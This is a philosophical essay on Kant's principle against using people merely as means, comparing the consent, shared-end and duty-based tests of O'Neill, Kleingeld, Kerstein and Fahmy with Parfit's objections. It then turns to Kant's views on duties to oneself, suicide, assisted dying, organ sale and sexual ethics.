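Kant writes that the lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing. In "Between Consenting Adults" (1985), O'Neill built a test on the word "cannot", and Korsgaard's test of possible assent is closely related. Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, quotes O'Neill's requirement that "nobody act in ways others cannot possibly consent to". For O'Neill, people can consent only if they could also refuse, and they can refuse only if withholding their agreement would stop or change the action. Deception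 takes this power away, as it did from the lender. So does coercion, since a mugger will take the wallet even if the victim says no.

The test counts too many acts as wrong. A passer-by who resuscitates an unconscious jogger doesn't seem to do anything wrong, though the jogger cannot refuse. Nor does a police officer who arrests a suspect, though the suspect cannot stop the arrest by withholding consent. The arrest is the more awkward example for a Kantian. Fahmy reports that Japa Pallikkathayil found at least four situations in which Kant himself permits force, including enforcing laws and punishing criminals.

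A defender of O'Neill could limit the test to cases where the agent has made the other person unable to consent. This excuses the passer-by, who did not cause the jogger's collapse. But Kerstein points out that it also excuses a man who assaults a woman after somebody else has drugged her. And it does not excuse the police officer, since he makes the suspect's refusal useless.

Another of Kerstein's counterexamples is weaker. Someone has hypnotised a taxi driver so that he cannot refuse a fare. A passenger who does not know this hails him, and does not seem to use him merely as a means. In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Samuel Kahn answers that O'Neill and Korsgaard are testing the agent's maxim, not the driver's state of mind. Nothing in an ordinary passenger's maxim prevents drivers from refusing.

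O'Neill also states the test in terms of maxims: we use someone as a mere means when we act on a maxim that they cannot also adopt. Kleingeld objects that this covers people whom nobody is using. Suppose a man whose maxim is never to help anyone lets a swimmer drown. The swimmer wants help and so cannot adopt his maxim, but he has no use for her. Kant denies that this sort of egoist uses anyone merely as a means. O'Neill's wording therefore fails to distinguish exploiting people from neglecting them.

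### Actual consent

Kleingeld proposes that we use someone merely as a means if and only if two conditions hold.

1. We use the person as a means to our own ends.
2. We do not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on the person's consent.

By consent she means genuine, actual consent to a particular use for a particular end. Someone has not genuinely consented if he agrees because of deception or manipulation, or if he is too young or confused to understand what he is agreeing to.

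Kleingeld's evidence includes lectures on natural law that Kant gave while he was writing the *Groundwork*. There he says that a servant with whom I make a contract is not merely a means, and that the servant "must also will it". In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, too, an employer needs a servant's agreement. When Kant says that the lender cannot possibly agree, Kleingeld takes him to be explaining why the lender has not agreed.

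Other philosophers had proposed simpler tests, on which the other person's actual consent is enough. Kleingeld adds the condition about moral principle because of cases like that of a genocidal dictator who performs dangerous medical experiments on members of a persecuted group. One victim, a utilitarian, welcomes the experiment because it will benefit so many people. The dictator laughs at this and would have used him whatever he said. Kleingeld concludes that the dictator uses him, like the other victims, merely as a means.

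A conscientious agent can also be wrong about whether someone has consented. In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, Kleingeld (2024) imagines a researcher who takes proper care to get consent from all her subjects, but one subject's identical twin gives it in her place. The researcher has not used the subject merely as a means. A man who overlooks a woman's obvious discomfort and believes that she has agreed to sex has no such excuse, because he is to blame for his false belief.

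Fahmy thinks the unconscious jogger is as much a problem for Kleingeld as for O'Neill. The passer-by wants to save the jogger's life and cannot do it without her body, so it is unclear why he is not using her. In 2024 Kleingeld added a better reply, that rescuers may presume that people who suddenly collapse want to live, unless they have evidence to the contrary. This gives the right verdict, but it moves Kleingeld's account closer to hypothetical consent, since the jogger has not actually agreed to anything.

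Theft poses another difficulty for Kleingeld's definition. A thief who takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car may never think about the bag's owner, so Fahmy argues that, on this definition, the thief does not use the owner at all. Yet Kant counts attacks on property as using the owner merely as a means. Kleingeld answers that a person's property is so closely connected to them that using it is a way of using them, as taking their kidney would be. That fits Kant's view, but Kleingeld's definition depends on the agent's reasoning, and the owner still plays no part in the thief's reasoning.

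Kerstein mentions an objection from the philosopher G. A. Cohen about trivial uses of people. A woman positions herself so that a stranger's body keeps the light out of her eyes. She uses him without his consent, but hardly anyone would call this wrong. Kleingeld could say that the woman may presume he does not mind, as long as she would move if he objected.

Critics also say that a consent test permits too much. Kerstein describes a rich man who offers to pay for a poor woman's children to attend excellent schools if she will become his slave. She understands the offer and accepts it. Kleingeld can condemn the rich man because his use of the woman as a slave would, by definition, not depend on her continuing consent.

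Sweatshops are a harder case. Claudia Blöser objected that sweatshop workers do consent, and Kleingeld answered that consent under the pressure they face is not genuine. But many ordinary employees also work because they need the money, so Kleingeld needs to say how bad people's alternatives must be before their consent stops counting.

Fahmy concludes more generally that some duties, such as the duty not to take someone's money, are sensitive to consent, and others are not. On her account, we use a person merely as a means if we use him in a way that violates any duty we owe him. This easily handles the cases of the jogger and the arrest, and it also explains how we can wrong someone who has agreed to lethal harm or to disrespect.

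The disadvantage is that we must know our duties before we can apply the test. Fahmy accepts this and derives the duties from the command to treat people as ends. The words "never merely as a means" then describe a kind of wrong but do not help us tell which acts are wrong.

Kahn rejects all consent accounts as readings of Kant. Kant thinks that people can use themselves merely as means, and that unmarried lovers use each other merely as means even if both are willing, so he cannot have had only consent in mind, whether actual or possible. Kleingeld can accept part of this, because she holds that there are some uses that nobody ought to consent to or ask for. But her two conditions do not include this limit, so Kahn's argument counts against them as a complete account of Kant's meaning. It does not show that a modern Kantian would be wrong to adopt them.

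### Sharing the end

Kant also writes that the lender cannot share the end of the borrower's action. Kerstein develops this into a test of what a person could rationally pursue. You cannot share my end if pursuing it would defeat another of your ends that you would refuse to give up even if you knew what was likely to follow. For example, a lender who needs her money for the rent cannot rationally aim at never getting it back.

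Taken alone, the test of whether the other person can share your end implies that fair competition is wrong. If two players each want to be the top player of the year, neither can share the other's end, yet they do nothing wrong by trying to beat each other. The test of possible consent seems too strict in other cases. If you lie to your sister-in-law to keep your wife's birthday party secret, she cannot consent to the lie, but it seems harsh to say that you use her merely as a means.

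In *How to Treat Persons*, Kerstein combines the two tests. We use someone merely as a means if he can neither consent to our use of him nor share the end for which we use him. The competitors agreed to play, and the sister-in-law would be glad to help keep the secret, so neither case meets this condition. Kerstein claims only that the condition is sufficient, so there may be other ways of using people merely as means.

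Kerstein wants to show that the Formula of Humanity is not "hopelessly vague", and he states his conditions without moral terms as far as possible. The review of *How to Treat Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that principles without moral content cannot guide judgement, and that Kerstein's are too long for anyone to use in deciding what to do. Fahmy would agree that such principles need moral content. But Kerstein's approach lets people who disagree about our duties agree on what his test implies, and so check it against cases.

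### Parfit's objections

Parfit argues in *On What Matters* (2011) that the ban on using people merely as means is either false or not much help. His rough definition follows the ordinary meaning of "merely": we use someone merely as a means if we use her and regard her as a mere tool. We regard her this way when we ignore her well-being and moral claims and are willing to treat her in whatever way best achieves our aims.

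Parfit imagines a gangster who regards the woman selling him coffee as a mere tool. The gangster would rob her if it suited him, but it doesn't, so he pays. On Parfit's definition, the gangster uses her merely as a means, yet he does nothing wrong in buying the coffee. If Parfit is right, the prohibition applies to attitudes, and we cannot use it to determine which acts are wrong.

A Kantian can reject Parfit's definition. Kant's main example of someone who uses another person merely as a means is a borrower who makes a false promise to a lender. This borrower may still care about the lender to some extent. He might refuse to murder her family for money, for example, or to make the false promise if it would bankrupt her. He then does not regard her as a mere tool, so Parfit's definition excludes him, which is good evidence that Parfit has defined something else.

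On O'Neill's test, a gangster who buys something from a seller is not using her merely as a means as long as she can refuse to serve him. But if he would pull out a gun when she refused, her refusal would not stop him, and an otherwise ordinary purchase seems to fail the test because of a threat he never made.

Kleingeld's work suggests another reply, though she does not discuss the gangster. She considers a man who roams parks looking for collapsed joggers to resuscitate because he wants to be famous. He uses the jogger he saves merely as a means to glory, yet duty requires him to save her life. Kleingeld compares him to Kant's shopkeeper, who charges a fair price out of self-interest. The outward action is permissible even though the maxim is not. By the same reasoning, the gangster does the right thing when he pays for his coffee, but his principle of treating people however it suits him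 is wrong.

This seems to support Parfit's suspicion that the prohibition is not really about acts. Kleingeld replies in a later article that some acts, such as deceiving, stealing and taking a person's organs without consent, always use someone merely as a means, whatever the agent's maxim. She concludes that such acts are strictly wrong. Buying coffee is not one of them, since decent people do it all the time. This is the best reply to the gangster case, because it lets us condemn the gangster's principle without condemning his purchase, and still explains how the prohibition can forbid particular acts.

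Parfit's other main objection concerns lies that save the listener's life. In his Tanner Lectures (2002), he supposes that a man called Grey has murdered someone, and that you will realise this unless I lie to you. You would be unable to hide what you knew, and Grey would kill you to protect himself. Parfit argues that if I told you the truth and Grey killed you, you could complain as you died that I should have lied. I could not defend myself by saying that it was impossible to deceive you with your consent. Parfit calls this impossibility a "merely technical problem" and compares the lie to life-saving surgery on someone who is unconscious.

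This is a serious objection to O'Neill and Korsgaard, since their tests rule out a lie that its victim would be grateful for. Kerstein's combined test does not rule it out, because you share the end of staying alive. Kleingeld could say that I may presume your consent, as a rescuer presumes the jogger's, because asking you would reveal the secret. But then she would have to stop treating all deception as strictly wrong.

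In *On What Matters*, Parfit also considers whether Kant's remark about the lender could be about rational consent, meaning what a person would have good enough reason to agree to. Parfit thinks we have personal reasons to protect ourselves and the people close to us, and impartial reasons to want things to go well for everyone. When these conflict, we often have good enough reason to act on either. A man could therefore rationally either refuse or agree to give his life for five strangers. If the test is rational consent, killing him to save them might not be using him merely as a means. Kleingeld says that Parfit counts this result against Kant's principle.

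She replies that Kant never held this principle. He never suggests that we may kill or steal whenever the victim could rationally agree, and he condemned theft unconditionally. Kahn adds that Kant does not argue from benefits and burdens in this way, even when he defends the duty to help others. The argument therefore fails as an objection to Kant, but it does count against Kantians who rely on rational consent.

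### Four cases

The table shows whether the agent uses someone merely as a means under each test. Kleingeld gives her own verdicts on the footbridge and organ cases, and Kerstein describes how the rational consent test would apply to both. The other verdicts follow from the definitions.

| Test | Pushing the man off the footbridge | Switching the trolley | Taking one patient's organs to save five | Deceiving the murderer |
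|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible consent (O'Neill) | Yes | No, if the test covers only people we use | Yes | Yes |
| Actual consent (Kleingeld) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Combined test (Kerstein) | Yes, unless he would give his life for the five | No | Yes, unless the patient would give his life for the five | Yes |
| Violated duty (Fahmy) | Yes | No | Yes | Only if we owe him the truth |
| Rational consent (discussed by Parfit) | Perhaps not | No | Perhaps not | Probably not |

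The first four tests give the same verdicts on the footbridge and the switch as most respondents to the PhilPapers Survey. In Parfit's version of the footbridge case, a bystander opens a trapdoor by remote control instead of pushing the man. The man falls in front of the train, and the impact sets off its automatic brake. The tests treat the trapdoor and the push alike, because the bystander needs the man's body in both cases.

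Kerstein's exception for a man who would give his life is odd. Suppose the man on the bridge is a hero who would have jumped if anyone had asked. He can share the end of saving the five, so pushing him without asking does not meet Kerstein's condition for using him merely as a means. The push fails Kleingeld's test, because the agent did not make it conditional on the man's consent.

O'Neill's test, as she words it, seems to forbid switching the trolley onto the side track. She requires that everyone "closely involved in or affected by" a proposal have a real possibility of refusing it, and the man on the side track is affected but cannot stop the trolley by objecting. Limiting the test to people we use avoids this result, because switching the trolley does not use him.

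The ban on using people merely as means doesn't forbid switching the trolley, but this doesn't prove that switching is permissible. The ban doesn't forbid reckless driving either, and Kleingeld insists that reckless driving is strictly wrong because drivers can do it only on an impermissible maxim. To defend switching, a Kantian also has to explain how we can knowingly kill the man on the side track while treating him as an end.

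*The Use of the Formula of Humanity* raises a possible problem for Kleingeld. If the formula's second half applies only to people we use, its first half might be limited in the same way, and we would then have no positive duties to anyone else. The article proposes rewording the formula's scope to avoid this. In her reply to critics, Kleingeld says that Kant describes our attitude to people as ends more broadly, in terms of promoting their humanity. Kant's example of the man who refuses to help supports her, because that man has a duty to people he is not using.

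Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher, questions whether Kant's principles rule out utilitarianism. In his London Review of Books review of *On What Matters*, he asks which of those principles we would violate by cutting up a young man for his organs to save five others, and how letting the five die would respect their humanity. A Kantian can answer that a surgeon who cuts up the young man uses him without his consent, but a surgeon who lets the five die does not use them. This answer assumes that using people is worse than leaving them to die, which utilitarians deny.

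*The Mere Means Objection*, a defence of utilitarianism, says that some critics overlook the word "merely". A utilitarian surgeon can point out that she gave the young man's interests the same weight as everyone else's, so she did not regard him as a mere tool. This reply works if Parfit's definition is correct, but not against the consent tests, which depend on whether he could refuse or whether his refusal would have mattered to her.

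Kleingeld argues that Korsgaard's test fails to condemn the surgeon who takes a young man's organs. An extreme altruist could agree to give up all his organs, she says, so nothing in the nature of the act makes consent impossible. But for Korsgaard, assent also requires knowledge and some power over what happens. If the young man had both and let the surgeon go ahead, he would be donating his organs. Korsgaard's test therefore does seem to condemn taking them from someone who has no say.

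On Kerstein's definition, the householder who lies to the murderer uses him, because he gives him a false belief and relies on him to act on it, and Kerstein counts using a person's reason as using the person. Without that definition, this is not obvious, since the householder wants the murderer out of the way, much as an usher might want a spectator out of the way. The murderer has not consented, and he cannot share the householder's end of keeping the intended victim alive.

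The consent tests therefore group the householder with the surgeon, which is strange. The review of Kerstein's book suggests why. Deception and coercion violate the Formula of Humanity most directly, while showing why killing violates it takes a longer argument. The reviewer recalls the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that soldiers who try to kill each other in battle can still show mutual respect.

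Kerstein discusses a similar problem about self-defence. Two muggers attack a man, who pushes one into the other and escapes. He uses the mugger without giving him any chance to refuse. We could add an exception to the test for using someone to prevent ourselves or others from being used merely as a means. But as it stands, this exception would also let the man throw an innocent passer-by at the muggers.

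A separate, more careful principle in *How to Treat Persons* lets us give one person's value less weight than another's if the first person has used someone merely as a means or treated someone merely as an obstacle, but only as far as we reasonably believe necessary to stop him from doing this to the second. For example, a hostage fleeing from terrorists may use one of them as a shield against the others' bullets. The principle would presumably also permit lying to the murderer, but not pushing the man off the footbridge, since he has done nothing. But the permission to lie depends on what the murderer is doing, not on his consent, so a Kantian who wants to condemn the surgeon and excuse the householder needs more than a consent test.

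### Whether anything can outweigh the prohibition

Kant thought it was always wrong to use a person merely as a means. Kleingeld did not discuss the justification for this prohibition in 2020, but in her reply to critics she says that, on her reading, using a person against his objections is never justified, even for an end that morality requires us to pursue.

Her critics are less strict. Oliver Sensen thinks we may use people merely as means when this is necessary to save lives or meet basic needs, for instance by taking property from an unwilling owner. Blöser agrees with Kant that using people merely as means is always wrong, but thinks we don't do so if they could rationally consent. Kleingeld replies that both positions would let us steal from a rich miser to feed the hungry, so neither leaves a strict duty not to steal. She adds that a just state should provide for people who cannot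 meet their own needs, so that they don't depend on charity or on others stealing for them. This is a good argument for public welfare, but it doesn't help a hungry person whose state provides none.

Kerstein openly gives up absolutism. He holds that using someone merely as a means is wrong pro tanto, which means there is always a strong moral reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh it. In his encyclopedia entry, he imagines that we could save a million people from a nuclear attack by using one person without giving that person a chance to refuse. Some philosophers think this would not be wrong, and a defender of the pro tanto view can explain why.

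The review of Kerstein's book objects that he has made Kant sound like Ross. For Kant, the fundamental principle of morality has no exceptions and never generates real dilemmas. Kerstein allows exceptions and does not rule out dilemmas, so the reviewer thinks he loses Kantian ethics' best claim to superiority, that it might unify all of morality. The objection shows how far Kerstein has moved from Kant, but it does not settle what we should do in the case of the million people.

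Kerstein needs to explain why five lives do not outweigh the prohibition if a million do. Otherwise, the surgeon could say that her patients' lives outweigh it too. He needs some reason to think that the prohibition is much weightier than the lives that breaking it would usually save. He does not have to name the exact number of lives that would outweigh it, since many sound moral distinctions have no sharp boundary.

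*I, Trolley* (2021) challenges absolutism without relying on enormous numbers. It accepts the usual verdicts on the switch and the footbridge, but considers cases that offer both kinds of option. For example, we might be able to save five people either by diverting the trolley toward two others or by pushing one man into its path. The article argues that we may choose the option that resembles pushing if it has better consequences than the one that resembles switching. An absolutist has to say instead that we may kill the two but not the one.

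A strict Kantian can reply that saving a million lives conflicts with the prohibition less often than it seems, because the prohibition does not apply when we save people without using anyone. For example, we could divert a missile away from a city even if we foresaw that it would kill someone in the countryside. If the only way to save the million is to use a person, we should ask for his consent. Kleingeld thinks people sometimes have a duty to consent, and few cases for such a duty could be stronger than this one. She suggests that we might be justified in presuming consent if there is no time to ask, though it is harder to presume that someone would agree to die than that a jogger would want to live.

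These replies no longer work if the person refuses. The strict Kantian may then say that persons have a dignity and not a price, so we may not sacrifice one to save a million. Since each of the million has the same dignity, the Kantian has to add that dignity limits what we may do to people and is not something we should preserve as much of as possible. This position is coherent and explains why we may not kill one person to save five, but it is much harder to accept when the alternative is the destruction of a city.

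A Kantian who cannot accept that we must not use the person might say that we should use him, but that we would still wrong him. We would then owe his family an apology and whatever compensation we could give. This preserves the idea that nobody's life is ours to sacrifice, but the Kantian must then admit that sometimes every option is wrong, which Kant denied.

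## Suicide, sex and the use of one's own body

Kant condemns suicide, selling one's own tooth and masturbation, even though the person who does these things consents to them. He thinks each of us has duties to the humanity in our own person and cannot release ourselves from them, so our consent does not settle what we may do to ourselves.

### Whether anyone has duties to himself

Many moral philosophers reject duties to oneself. Stellino (2020), in *Immanuel Kant. The Moral Duty of Self-Preservation*, cites John Stuart Mill, who held that faults affecting only ourselves are not properly immoral, and Bernard Williams, who called duties to oneself "fraudulent items". A common objection is that the person to whom a duty is owed can cancel it, as you can cancel a debt I owe you. I could then presumably cancel a duty to myself whenever I liked, so it would not bind me.

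Kant saw the difficulty and answered that a human being is both a creature of nature, who is under the obligation, and a free rational being, who imposes it (6:417–418). A modern Kantian can give a simpler answer. I may waive what serves my interests, but my worth as a person is not one of my interests, so I have no authority to waive the respect it requires.

Kant also claimed that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all, because only a law of my own reason can bind me to other people. This argument is less convincing, since even if all my duties come from my own reason, it does not follow that I owe any of them to myself.

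Some Kantians reject Kant's verdicts but keep part of his strictness, because they still believe in duties to oneself and so can criticise an act that harms nobody and that nobody complains about. Without such duties, a philosopher can still object to a suicide that abandons young children, or to a trade in organs that exploits the poor, but has no objection to masturbation.

### Why Kant condemned suicide

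Ethics of Suicide's *Immanuel Kant*, a selection from his writings, includes three arguments from his published works. In the *Groundwork*, a man is sick of life after a series of misfortunes (4:422). His maxim is to shorten his life, out of self-love, when living longer threatens more evil than satisfaction. Kant thinks the function of self-love is to make us preserve our lives, so a system of nature in which it led people to destroy their lives would contradict itself.

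Even sympathetic readers tend to give up this argument. Paton called it Kant's weakest. Korsgaard objects that nothing prevents the man from willing that both the instinct and its purpose disappear. The argument also covers only suicide from self-love, so it does not apply to someone who kills himself to protect others.

Kant's second argument, from the Formula of Humanity, is that a man who kills himself to escape his troubles uses his own person merely as a means of keeping his condition tolerable until he dies (4:429). But the formula does not mention suicide. Dowie (2022), in *Suicide and Homicide*, follows Wood in pointing out that Kant needs a further premise, that suicide always fails to respect humanity in one's own person. Kantians who permit some suicides deny that it always does.

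In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant argues that a person who kills himself destroys the subject of morality in himself and so removes morality from the world, as far as he can (6:422–423). He adds that nobody could have the authority to withdraw from all obligation. Dowie cites the philosopher Paul Edwards's reply that a duty to do what is right while we are alive does not imply a duty to stay alive as long as possible. And if we had to keep as much morality in the world as we could, we would seem to have a duty to produce more people, a conclusion Kant does not draw.

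For Kant, suicide requires an intention to destroy oneself. He told his students that neither a soldier who fights to the death nor a drunkard who shortens his life commits suicide, though he considered the soldier noble and the drunkard imprudent. He thought that Lucretia, a Roman noblewoman who killed herself after a king's son raped her, should instead have fought to the death in defence of her honour. He also said that a woman should give up her life if she can save it only by surrendering her body to someone else. Soble (2003), in *Kant and Sexual Perversion*, finds this deplorable, and asks how a woman who submits under threat of death has voluntarily dishonoured her humanity.

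### The cases Kant left as questions

After his discussion of suicide in 1797, Kant lists several cases and does not say what he thinks of them (6:423–424).

- Curtius, a legendary Roman, plunged to certain death to save his country. Was this suicide, or was it heroic, as martyrdom may be?
- May someone kill himself to avoid an unjust death sentence, as Seneca did with Nero's permission?
- Frederick the Great carried poison in war, presumably so that his captors could not force him to accept a ransom that would harm his country. Was his intention criminal?
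- A man whom a mad dog had bitten felt the disease coming on, and killed himself so that he would not harm others in his madness. Did he do wrong?
- May a person risk his life by having himself inoculated against smallpox?

Some scholars take these questions as evidence that Kant allowed exceptions. But according to Stellino, Yvonne Unna showed in 2003 that Kant answered or suggested answers to four of the five elsewhere, and that he never approved of suicide. In lectures of the 1790s, for example, Kant said that Curtius acted contrary to duty (27:629). Dowie reports that Kant thought the bitten man should look for a cure or have others restrain him permanently.

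Unna's findings are good evidence of what Kant believed, but Kant's arguments do not clearly support these answers. Frederick would have given up his life for his country's good, not for his own comfort. Kant could say that the king would still have used himself as a means, but so does a soldier who holds a bridge knowing that he will die there. Unlike the soldier's plan, the king's requires his own death. To condemn the king, a Kantian therefore has to hold that intending one's own death is wrong whatever the purpose, and neither argument in the *Groundwork* shows this.

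### Hill's ideal person

Hill (1991), in *Self-regarding suicide*, asks how an ideal person would regard suicide that harms nobody and violates nobody's rights. His examples include people who die out of apathy or self-contempt, and one who calculates that his future holds more pain than pleasure. Hill thinks an ideal person would value life as a rational, autonomous agent for its own sake, and not only for its pleasures. He makes an exception when life falls below a threshold because of severe suffering that nothing can relieve or make up for.

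Hill keeps Kant's premise that rational life has a value of its own, but gives up the premise that this value is beyond all comparison. He proposes an ideal in place of Kant's strict duty, and considers some suicides "justified and even commendable". His later essay, *Killing Ourselves*, adds an ideal of appreciating the good things in life, which may give people a reason to go on living even as their powers of reasoning decline.

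Hill's view explains why an apathetic suicide can seem regrettable even when nobody else has grounds for complaint. Its weak point is the threshold, since it needs to explain why great suffering can outweigh the value of rational life but lesser suffering cannot.

### Velleman on dignity and benefit

Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, argues that no such weighing makes sense. During a year of chemotherapy, he listened to a philosopher defend, cigarette in hand, his right to live and die smoking. Velleman felt insulted, and later concluded that this was because the smoker had assumed that an early death matters only as a loss to the person who dies, which enough pleasure could offset.

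1. What is good for a person matters only because the person matters.
2. So a person has a value that does not depend on his interests. Kant calls this value dignity.
3. A value that depends on another value cannot outweigh it, just as the value of a means cannot outweigh the value of its end.
4. So nobody may end his life simply because he would be better off dead.

The third step is doubtful. Even if my comfort matters only because I matter, it does not follow that my survival must come before my comfort. We may want a dying friend's suffering to stop precisely because we care about her for her own sake. Velleman would say that ending her life for this reason trades her for relief. But the relief is for her, so it is not obvious that anyone has treated her as something to trade.

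Velleman keeps Kant's premise that dignity cannot be exchanged for benefits but drops the assumption that respecting a person always means keeping them alive. Librarians destroy tattered books out of respect for them, and in his view death can similarly be a way of respecting someone who is irretrievably losing the capacities that give a person dignity. Pain can cause this loss when it is so bad that the patient can pursue nothing except relief.

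### Cholbi's two exceptions

Cholbi (2017), in *Dignity and Assisted Dying*, stays closer to Kant. He accepts a duty to oneself to preserve one's rational agency, and supports it with an argument he takes partly from Velleman. Cholbi argues that our wide discretion over our own lives must rest on something that is not up to us. If its basis were also up to us, our discretion over that basis would need a further basis, and so on without end. He thinks the discretion rests on the value of our rational agency. This argument gives us a reason to respect rational agency, but respecting it may not always require preserving it, as Velleman's own exception shows.

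Cholbi allows suicide and assisted dying in two kinds of hopeless case. In one, a person has permanently lost the capacity to choose ends and means, for instance through severe dementia. Because that capacity was the source of her dignity, helping her to die does not violate her dignity, and she may ask for this help in advance.

Cholbi's other exception is a person he calls a nihilist, who can still reason morally but has permanently lost every aim that could give her a reason to go on living. Kant objects to giving up one's rational agency for the sake of happiness. A pessimist who kills himself does this, because he still has aims but expects to fail at them. The nihilist no longer has any ends whose fulfilment would make her happy, so her suicide would not be for the sake of happiness. Cholbi concludes that Kant was wrong to think that even a fragment of rational agency is enough to rule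 out suicide.

This exception is much harder to accept. Depression can make people feel permanently without purpose when they are not, so neither the nihilist nor her doctor could easily know that her condition will last. Cholbi also says that we no longer owe respect to people in this state. That cannot be true of someone who can understand an argument, keep a promise and refuse our help.

### A patient who asks to die

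Suppose a woman with incurable cancer has a few weeks to live and asks her doctor to help her die. The table compares philosophers' verdicts on three versions of her case. Some of these verdicts follow from a philosopher's principles but are not stated explicitly.

| | She can bear the pain, but expects more suffering than pleasure | Pain that nobody can relieve leaves her unable to care about anything else | She asked in advance, and has now lost the capacity to reason for good |
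|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | No | No | Unclear |
| Hill | Within her rights, but short of the ideal | Yes | Yes |
| Velleman | No | Perhaps | Probably |
| Cholbi | No | Only if she can never set ends again | Yes |

Many people would let the woman decide in the first version. So would the Philosophers' Brief, which six philosophers, including Rawls, submitted to the US Supreme Court in support of a right to assisted suicide. It holds that a person may live and die by his own convictions about the value of his life. Dowie also argues, on Kantian grounds, that nobody has to go on living when the future offers only profound suffering. Velleman and Cholbi disagree, because they think respect for the woman's choices presupposes respect for the woman, which rules out ending her life for her own benefit.

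A small change to the case raises a problem for Velleman. Suppose the woman turns down another round of chemotherapy, which would give her two more months, because she wants to spend her last weeks comfortably at home. Hardly anyone thinks this is wrong, and Kant can permit it because she does not intend to die. But Velleman also criticises the smoker, who does not intend to die but accepts an earlier death for the sake of pleasure, and the woman seems to accept one for the sake of comfort.

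In the second version, her pain justifies her death only once it has damaged her ability to reason, and by then she may be unable to make a sound decision. Velleman accepts that such a patient is in the "twilight" of her autonomy, though he thinks she still has to take part in the decision. Hill avoids this problem because he thinks a patient who is suffering terribly may decide while her mind is clear.

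The third version raises the question of how early she may act. Dennis Cooley argues that people who know they will lose their personhood to dementia have a Kantian duty to end their lives before that happens. *Dignity, Dementia and Death* argues that Kant's principles do not even permit this in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, although living on after the loss of personhood can be an affront to the dignity of the person who once existed. Cholbi also rejects a duty to die, and he would let the woman receive help to die only after she can no longer reason.

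These arguments do not settle what the law should be. Kant's duty of self-preservation is a duty of virtue, which the state cannot enforce. Cholbi thinks the state may still refuse to make breaking it easier, just as we should not offer drink to a problem drinker. In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman argues that respecting people's autonomy is not the same as giving them more options. He thinks the option of dying can make some lives less worth living, because someone who wants to live may feel she has to justify staying alive once she could choose to die. This concern does not depend on Kant, and someone who sees nothing morally wrong with the woman's choice could share it.

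### Teeth and kidneys

Kant calls it partial self-murder to give away or sell a tooth for transplant into someone else's mouth, or to be castrated to make an easier living as a singer (6:423). But he allows the amputation of a diseased limb, because it preserves life. He does not consider cutting one's hair a crime, since hair is not an organ, though he thinks selling it is "not entirely free from blame".

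Kant explains that we may not dispose of ourselves as a mere means to some end of our own liking. In his lectures he adds that a human being is not a thing, and so cannot be his own property (27:386). But someone who gives away a tooth destroys neither his life nor his capacity to choose, so Kant's objection to suicide does not extend to this case unless he can also show that using a part of the body as a means amounts to using the whole person merely as a means.

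Kant's verdict is especially implausible for a living kidney donor, who saves another person's life and usually stays healthy. A Kantian can see the gift as fulfilling the duty to help others. Selling the kidney is more controversial, because putting a price on it may imply that the seller is for sale too. Velleman compares selling one's life with selling oneself into slavery, but a person who sells a kidney keeps both her life and her freedom. The better Kantian objection is to buyers who take advantage of someone's poverty. This objection would condemn many actual sales, but not a sale by a comfortable person who wants the money for a holiday. To condemn that sale too, a Kantian must appeal to a duty to oneself close to the one Kant had in mind.

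### Masturbation and the purposes of nature

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant argues that nature intends sexual love to preserve the species, as it intends love of life to preserve the individual (6:424–425). He holds that masturbation produces a desire contrary to this purpose, and he thinks it so shameful that people avoid even naming it. He considers it worse than suicide in one respect, because suicide takes courage, whereas the masturbator weakly surrenders to an animal impulse and loses all respect for himself.

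Kant admits that it is hard to prove that masturbation is wrong. He argues that a man throws away his personality when he uses himself merely as a means of satisfying an animal drive. Soble separates this argument from the appeal to nature and rejects both. He objects that occasional masturbation doesn't prevent the survival of the species, and that it is unclear why a person who masturbates uses himself *merely* as a means. Soble also points out that Kant condemns gluttony and drunkenness but not eating and drinking for pleasure. By the same standard, Kant should object only to sexual pleasure that clouds a person's reason or damages his health.

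Kant's condemnation of homosexuality depends even more on the appeal to nature. In the lectures, he classes homosexual sex with masturbation and bestiality as crimes against nature that degrade us below the animals. He argues that sex ought to preserve the species without debasing the person, but only the requirement to preserve the species distinguishes same-sex couples from other couples.

These verdicts rest on the premise that nature gives a human capacity its purpose, and that we wrong ourselves by using it against that purpose. Kant relies on something similar when he says that self-love exists to preserve life and, in his account of lying as a wrong to oneself, that speech exists to communicate thoughts. But this premise does not fit his own theory. Mertens, in *Sexual Desire and the Importance of Marriage in Kant's Philosophy of Law*, notes that Kant denies that we can derive duties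 from the special characteristics of human nature, and finds that his views on sexual desire rest partly on such characteristics.

Kant is also inconsistent in applying the premise that sex is for procreation. He says that a couple need not intend to have children for their marriage to be valid, since otherwise the marriage would end when they could no longer have any (6:277). He also asks whether a husband and wife may have sex when she is pregnant or infertile, and suggests that a "permissive law" might allow it in order to prevent something worse (6:426). If infertile couples may marry, the premise does not explain why two men may not.

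### Sex, marriage and treating people as things

Kant has another worry about sex, which does not depend on procreation. In the lecture *Duties towards the Body in Respect of Sexual Impulse*, he says that sexual desire is directed at another human being as an object of enjoyment, not at their work or services. Once a lover has satisfied a purely sexual desire, he says, the other person is like a lemon sucked dry. He grants that sexual love can be combined with concern for the other person's happiness, but thinks that by itself it is only appetite.

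In the Doctrine of Right, Kant concludes that a person who gives himself up for another's sexual enjoyment makes himself into a thing (6:278). He thinks nobody can hand over only part of his body, because a person is a unity. His solution is marriage, which he defines as a union of two people of different sexes for lifelong possession of each other's sexual attributes. Each spouse acquires the other as if the other were a thing, but because the acquisition is mutual, both regain their personality.

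*What's So Special About Legalized Sex?* sides with early critics who rejected this account. It denies that sex necessarily involves treating someone as an object, and that marriage necessarily solves the problem when it does. If it is wrong for one person to become a thing, it is hard to see why it would stop being wrong when a second person becomes one too. Kant's defenders can reply that each partner's right over the other prevents either from simply using the other and leaving. But a husband with a legal right to his wife can still treat her with contempt, and an unmarried couple can treat each other with love and respect.

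Some modern Kantians share Kant's worry that sex turns people into objects but change his solution. In "Could It Be Worth Thinking about Kant on Sex and Marriage?" (1993), Herman compares Kant with feminists such as Andrea Dworkin, who argued that sex in a male-dominated society turns women into objects. Herman takes seriously Kant's idea that good intentions may not be enough, and that a public institution can help secure each partner's standing as a person with a life of her own. This idea does not require the partners to be of different sexes.

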